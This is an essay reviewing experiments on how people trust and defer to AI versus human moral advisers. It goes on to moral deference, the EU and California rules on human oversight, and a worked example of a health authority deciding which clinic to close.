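In four studies with 2,604 people in the UK, Myers and Everett compared trust in AI and human advisers. The first study gave 1,008 people dilemmas in which killing one person would save several. Each person then read an adviser's recommendation, which appealed either to the greater good or to the duty not to kill. Some people believed the adviser was a human expert and others believed it was an AI, but the justifications were worded identically. People trusted the AI less and were less willing to rely on it in future. They also said they would blame someone more for following the AI's advice than for following the human's.

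Utilitarian advice reduced trust in both kinds of adviser when the victim was a means to saving the others, as when a father smothers his crying baby so that soldiers won't find the people hiding with them. When the death was a side effect, as when someone redirects poisonous gas into a room with one person in it, people trusted the utilitarian adviser more. But 70 per cent of participants favoured the sacrifice in those cases, and people trust advisers who agree with them. After the researchers controlled for agreement, people trusted the adviser who advised against the sacrifice more than the utilitarian one in both kinds of case.

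The second study, with 1,030 people, added dilemmas about impartial help. In one, a man must choose between giving his savings to a charity that prevents malaria abroad and helping to buy a guide dog for a child at his son's school. People again trusted utilitarian advisers less, but once the researchers controlled for agreement, the distrust remained only for advice to kill someone. Advice about clinics mostly concerns side effects and impartiality, so people may distrust it less than advice to smother a baby.

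People also expected AI advisers to be utilitarian, and were more surprised when they weren't. In the last study, 377 people compared four unnamed advisers on a case in which a man will blow up an office unless an employee kills a colleague. Almost half (48.5 per cent) thought the adviser who always recommended killing was the most likely to be an AI. This expectation doesn't fit most language models, which refuse to push the man off the footbridge.

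One of the four advisers refused to kill one person to save five but would kill one to save a thousand. People trusted this adviser less than the one who always refused, and about as much as the one who always recommended killing. An AI adviser that responds sensibly to the stakes may therefore earn less trust than one that always refuses.

These findings come from a few extreme cases. Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets (2023), in *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians*, point out that research on whom people trust has used a limited set of sacrificial dilemmas and has not tested features such as whether the harm is fatal. Lower trust also doesn't mean people think the advice is worse. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, took dilemmas from The Ethicist, a New York Times advice column. Their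 187 participants, who included scholars and clergy, found GPT-4's answers about as useful as the columnist's, and 57 per cent preferred GPT-4's when they had to choose.

### People follow advisers they distrust

*Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), a summary of research on 6,896 people in 12 countries, reports that people trusted AI advisers less than human ones but still tended to move their judgements towards the AI's advice, especially when it was deontological. Ratings of trust therefore do not show how people use the advice.

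Wolff (2026), in *What Should (A)I Do?*, ran four studies and found no meaningful difference between the influence of AI and human advisers. In nine sacrificial dilemmas, deontological advice reliably increased deontological choices, while utilitarian advice had little effect. In twenty everyday dilemmas, both selfish and altruistic advice changed people's decisions. In the third study, people received advice from a human and an AI at the same time. They mostly followed the advisers when the two agreed, and otherwise went by what the advice said and how helpful it seemed rather than who gave it. In the fourth study, people who had already decided often changed their minds after hearing the opposite advice. Wolff concludes that people use moral advice as a shortcut to save effort.

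In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) tested whether people respond to the adviser, the reasons or just the recommendation. They used everyday dilemmas, such as whether to sell a laptop to an uncle for the agreed $200 or to a stranger online for $300. In their first study, GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but some of the 189 participants believed that a philosopher called Frederick Shields had written it. They rated Shields as more reliable than the AI, but the advice attributed to him was no more persuasive.

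In the second study, 490 people first asked a system called AdviceAI their own questions. Some got useful answers and others got nonsense, such as a suggestion that a person with lazy teammates hold daily interpretive dance sessions. Everyone then received ordinary advice on a dilemma they had already answered. Those who had seen the nonsense trusted AdviceAI much less than the others did, but its advice changed their answers about as much as it changed the others'.

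In the third study, AdviceAI told 663 people to choose the selfish option and gave either sensible reasons, no reasons or absurd ones (laptops might become sentient and feel underappreciated). The version without reasons, which recommended the online sale and then restated the facts, moved people's answers an average of 6.9 points towards the selfish option on a 100-point scale. Sensible reasons did no better, and absurd reasons moved answers 6.9 points the other way. Landes and colleagues infer that people defer to the recommendation itself unless something about the advice looks wrong.

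That inference goes a little too far. The obvious reason to break the promise to the uncle was the extra $100, and the version "without reasons" mentioned it again. This reminder may have been why people changed their answers, and a longer argument may have added nothing. A dilemma with a good reason that most people overlook would be a better test.

*Robots in the moral loop* (2025) is the most realistic study. For three months, 62 US military cadets took part in simulated command exercises with an assistant, which was a robot for 41 of them and a human for 21. Each cadet then faced an imaginary wartime choice with five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to save the civilians to doing the reverse. The assistant recommended minimising total deaths, and 20 of the cadets with a robot and 10 of those with a human changed their answers. It then recommended minimising civilian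 deaths, and 28 of those 30 changed again, 16 of them returning to their original answers.

The cadets who worked with the robot did not say they were deferring to it. "I do not trust the morals of a computer," one wrote. According to *Robots in the moral loop*, those who agreed with the robot's advice gave reasons of their own, such as that fewer deaths are better. These may have been their real reasons, or the cadets may have thought of them afterwards to explain a change the advice had caused.

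### Why the findings differ

Low trust and strong influence are compatible. Someone may distrust a stranger's character and still be persuaded by his point about the bus timetable.

Some of the apparent influence may also arise because people who answer the same question twice reconsider, or guess that the researchers want a different answer. The cadet study had no group that answered twice without receiving advice. Answering twice can't explain all of the change, though, because the people who read absurd reasons also did so and moved away from the recommendation. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) reports substantial changes in people's moral judgements after a language model argued against them, but cautions that it did not compare the model's counterarguments with human ones.

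The studies' findings on utilitarian advice seem to conflict. The advice had little effect in Wolff's sacrificial dilemmas, but almost half of the cadets changed their answers after hearing it. The number of options may explain this. A cadet could accept slightly more civilian deaths without accepting the extreme option, whereas a yes-or-no question can miss a rise in someone's support for a sacrifice from 20 to 40 out of 100. The cadets were also training for war, where many people think soldiers and civilians have different claims to protection. And they all heard the utilitarian advice first, so it is unclear from this study how they would have responded if they had heard it second.

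Deontological advice also has more influence than consequentialist advice when it comes from humans. Bostyn and Roets found in 2017 that people conformed to deontological majorities but not to consequentialist ones. If officials respond the same way, they will be less likely to notice when an adviser wrongly opposes a closure than when it wrongly recommends one. Some chatbots already favour inaction, so the two biases could reinforce each other.

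The findings also conflict on whether human or AI advisers lose more trust by giving utilitarian advice. In the 12-country research, people's preference for human advisers was strongest when the advice was utilitarian. In the second UK study, human advisers lost more trust than AI advisers when they recommended a killing. But that difference appeared only after Myers and Everett controlled for agreement, which may be why the results differ.

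The evidence on whether giving reasons makes AI advice more influential is also mixed. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) reports that AI recommendations with reasoning influenced moral judgements about as much as social pressure from humans did, while unexplained recommendations had less influence. Landes and colleagues found that reasons made no difference, and they report that Krügel and colleagues found the same with a sacrificial dilemma. Perhaps reasons add influence only when they tell people something new. Researchers could test this by giving the same people some dilemmas with obvious reasons and some with reasons that are easy to miss.

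Finally, whether people trust AI more than humans depends on which humans. Zhang, Jing and Gu (2026), in *Who Gets More Trust—AI or Humans, and Why?*, found that people in China and the United States trusted AI less than they trusted people close to them, but more than they trusted distant people. They studied trust in general, not moral advice. Still, an official might well trust an AI adviser less than a longtime colleague but more than a consultant she has just met.

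### What a human check adds

An official who can reject a system's advice does not automatically improve its decisions. Suppose she reviews its answers to a long series of questions with two possible answers, such as which of two bus routes more patients will use. Let e be the share of its answers that are wrong, a the share of wrong answers that she rejects, and b the share of right answers that she rejects. The official and the system together are wrong at the rate

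e(1 − a) + (1 − e)b

Suppose the system is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and she rejects 30 per cent of its wrong answers and 5 per cent of its right ones. Together they are wrong 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 11.5 per cent of the time, which is worse than the system alone. The system gives nine right answers for every wrong one, so she would improve on it only if she rejected wrong answers at more than nine times the rate at which she rejected right ones.

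The laptop experiments suggest this could be difficult. People noticed when AdviceAI talked about sentient laptops, but its poor record on other questions did not make its next recommendation less persuasive. A bad forecast about buses would probably be harder to notice than a claim about sentient laptops, because it would look much more like a good forecast.

The formula works only where somebody can later find out which answer was right. Nobody can find out the right weight to give a missed treatment against a long wait, so the official's job here is instead to make sure that the authority has chosen the weights and can defend them.

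### Moral deference

Moral deference means adopting a moral judgement because an adviser holds it, without understanding the reasons for it. Most people happily defer to physicists about the phases of matter, but many find it odd to believe that eating meat is wrong only because a priest or an ethics professor says so. Landes and colleagues collect philosophers' objections to moral deference, several of which fit together into one argument.

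1. People who impose a loss should understand why it is justified, well enough to explain it and to recognise when a new fact would change the answer.
2. Good people act on the reasons themselves, such as a patient's fear of the journey, and not merely on a report that there are good reasons.
3. People keep the ability to recognise such reasons only by using it.
4. Someone who defers does not gain this understanding, act on the reasons or practise the skill.
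5. So deferring is a bad way to make moral decisions, even when the adviser is right.

The main reply is that people rightly defer to wiser friends. The philosopher Karen Jones describes a man in a housing cooperative who is bad at noticing sexism. He learns to trust the women who live there when they object to an applicant, even if he can't see the problem himself. This seems wiser than insisting on his own judgement. David Enoch adds that if a friend is more likely than you to know whether an act would wrong somebody, refusing to defer puts other people at greater risk of being wronged so that you can work out the answer yourself.

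Enoch's reply is strong against the second premise when the stakes are high. The valley's patients would surely rather keep a clinic that ought to stay open than lose it because an official acted on her own mistaken view of the reasons.

It does less damage to the first premise, at least for public decisions. Suppose a patient asks whether the valley clinic would have stayed open if fewer people had needed the town clinic. An official who only deferred to the system can't answer him herself. But she could ask the system and pass on its answer. If she did this often enough, she might come to understand the reasons and no longer need to defer. The man in the cooperative might likewise learn to notice sexism for himself.

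An AI adviser also differs from a wise friend in how people come to rely on it. Trusting a friend is sensible because we have seen her get things right, and we would stop if her advice became absurd. People who saw AdviceAI recommend interpretive dance for every problem rated it as less trustworthy, but followed its next piece of advice about as much as everyone else did. The reply defends people who defer to advisers with a good record, so it does not defend these participants, who followed the advice without taking the record into account.

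Landes and colleagues add that deferring to a language model is especially inappropriate because it produces likely text without any concern for the truth. This seems less important than how often its advice has been right. Sailors rightly rely on barometers, which have no concern for the truth either. But a moral adviser's record is much harder to check than a barometer's.

As for the third premise, the staff of the German bank who handed loan decisions to software did lose skills. But the persuasion experiments cannot show whether moral skill declines in the same way, because none of them measured people's unaided judgement over time. Researchers could test this by following two groups of hospital managers for several years, one with an AI adviser and one without, and then giving both a difficult case to decide without the adviser. Loss of skill would also make people worse at catching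 the adviser's errors. If the official in the earlier example came to reject only 10 per cent of wrong answers, the combined error rate would rise from 11.5 to 13.5 per cent. The danger is probably greater for doctors who allocate beds every week than for a board that closes one clinic in a decade, because the board has little practice to lose.

### Verdicts, questions and descriptions

An adviser can question users instead of giving a verdict. In 2020, Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed a "Socratic" assistant that does this to help users find gaps in their facts and contradictions in their reasoning. Such an assistant might ask the authority whether it really means to count a missed cancer treatment the same as a missed foot check, or whether officials would still close the valley clinic if their own parents lived there.

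This avoids much of the objection to deference, because the officials have to supply the answers. But it takes time, which a doctor with two patients and one intensive-care bed does not have. Questions can also steer people. A system that asked five questions about hardship in the valley and none about the town would effectively be recommending closing the town clinic. The authority could check for this by counting how often the questions move people in each direction.

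An adviser could also describe the losses without ranking them. It could set out the six o'clock start and the lost day's pay in the valley, and then the months of pain that a longer wait would mean for someone in the town. These descriptions could help officials imagine the losses better than a table of figures would. But if the system describes one side more vividly, officials may favour that side for that reason alone, as people favoured Sheri Summers.

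The authority could also ask for the best case for each closure. Most of the cadets who followed the first recommendation changed their answers again after the second, so the side presented second may have an advantage. *Robots in the moral loop* recommends presenting competing values at the same time. Wolff's third study offers some support, because people who received conflicting advice based their choices on its content. But they also based them on how helpful the advice seemed, and a weaker case may seem more helpful if it is better written.

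It would probably help if officials recorded their own view before seeing any advice. The advice could still influence them, since people in Wolff's fourth study changed decisions they had already made. But the authority could see how far the advice had changed their views and ask them why.

### Two legal lines between advising and deciding

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems it classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and override or stop it. Organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

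A system that only gives advice can still count as high-risk under the Act. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes emergency patient triage and public authorities' decisions about who is eligible for essential services such as healthcare. A system with a listed use can avoid the classification if, among other things, it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. So a system that recommended which patient should get the last intensive-care bed would probably be high-risk even if a doctor made the final choice. Advice on closing a clinic is less clearly covered, because it doesn't involve judging whether any particular person is eligible for care.

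The oversight duty does not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had moved the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. The earlier date applies to triage and eligibility.

California adopted a simpler rule in September 2026, banning firing decisions made by AI alone. Such a rule excludes the bottom row of the table of delegation, and arguably a default that nobody reads. On its own, though, it would allow a manager to follow the system's recommendation every time, as long as she made the decision.

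The European test depends on how much the system influences the result, and the persuasion experiments suggest that this is the better question. It is also harder to answer, because a court can easily establish whether a manager signed a dismissal letter but would struggle to work out what she would have done without the advice, unless she had written down her own view first.

### The clinic decision, step by step

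The health authority could divide the clinic decision, with the board setting the weights in public before anyone runs the forecasts. If the board waited for the forecasts, members who favoured one closure could pick the weight that led to it. After hearing from patients in both places, the board settles on the same range as before, counting a missed treatment as 20 to 40 times as bad as a long wait. It also rules out any option that would break a promise.

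The AI system makes the forecasts, and the authority's statisticians check its method against what happened after closures elsewhere. The system again predicts 60 missed treatments if the valley clinic closes and 1,800 long waits if the town clinic closes, so it reports that the choice depends on how much a missed treatment counts relative to a long wait.

Myers and Everett think AI advisers might be useful for raising options that people avoid mentioning because of what others would think of them. Here, the system might also propose replacing both clinics with one halfway between them, which no official wants to be the first to suggest. The board considers the idea and finds it can't afford the building.

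Two board members then spend a day in each place. In the valley, a nurse tells them that she also visits 35 housebound patients, whose treatments do not appear in the clinic's records. The system can summarise letters much faster than the board members can read them, but nobody has written to the authority about these patients. If the valley clinic closes, the nurse will lose her job and each of these patients will miss a treatment, which raises the total number of missed treatments from 60 to 95. Even at the lowest weight, 95 missed treatments are as bad as 1,900 long waits, so every weight in the agreed range now favours closing the town clinic.

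The system had made no mistake with the data it received. An adviser that asked questions might have found the problem by asking who depends on the clinic but doesn't appear in its records, though somebody would still have had to find the nurse. The board members spend just as long in the town, and they might have learned something there that pointed the other way.

Before seeing the final ranking, each member writes down which clinic she would close and why. The board then sees the ranking, discusses it and votes. If the members' votes nearly always match the system's ranking, even when their first views did not, the authority should ask whether it has delegated more than it intended. If the total had stayed at 60, the board would have had to choose a weight within the range and record that it had done so.

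The chair answers to the people who lose, in person, at a meeting in the town. She would be unwise to tell them that the system recommended the closure, because participants in Myers and Everett's research said they would blame someone more for following an AI's advice than for following the same advice from a human. Saying so would also be misleading, since the board chose the weights and cast the votes. She can tell the patients how much weight a missed treatment was given, and about the 35 people the records left out. She can also say that a forecast of fewer than 45 missed treatments in the valley would have reversed the decision.

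Meeting them also shows some of the recognition respect that Susienka thinks decision-makers owe to the people they decide about. But the town's patients will also want to know how the authority will shorten their waits and when it will check whether the forecasts were right. A man facing four more months of back pain may still think the board gave too little weight to long waits, but he will at least know what the weight was and whom to challenge.
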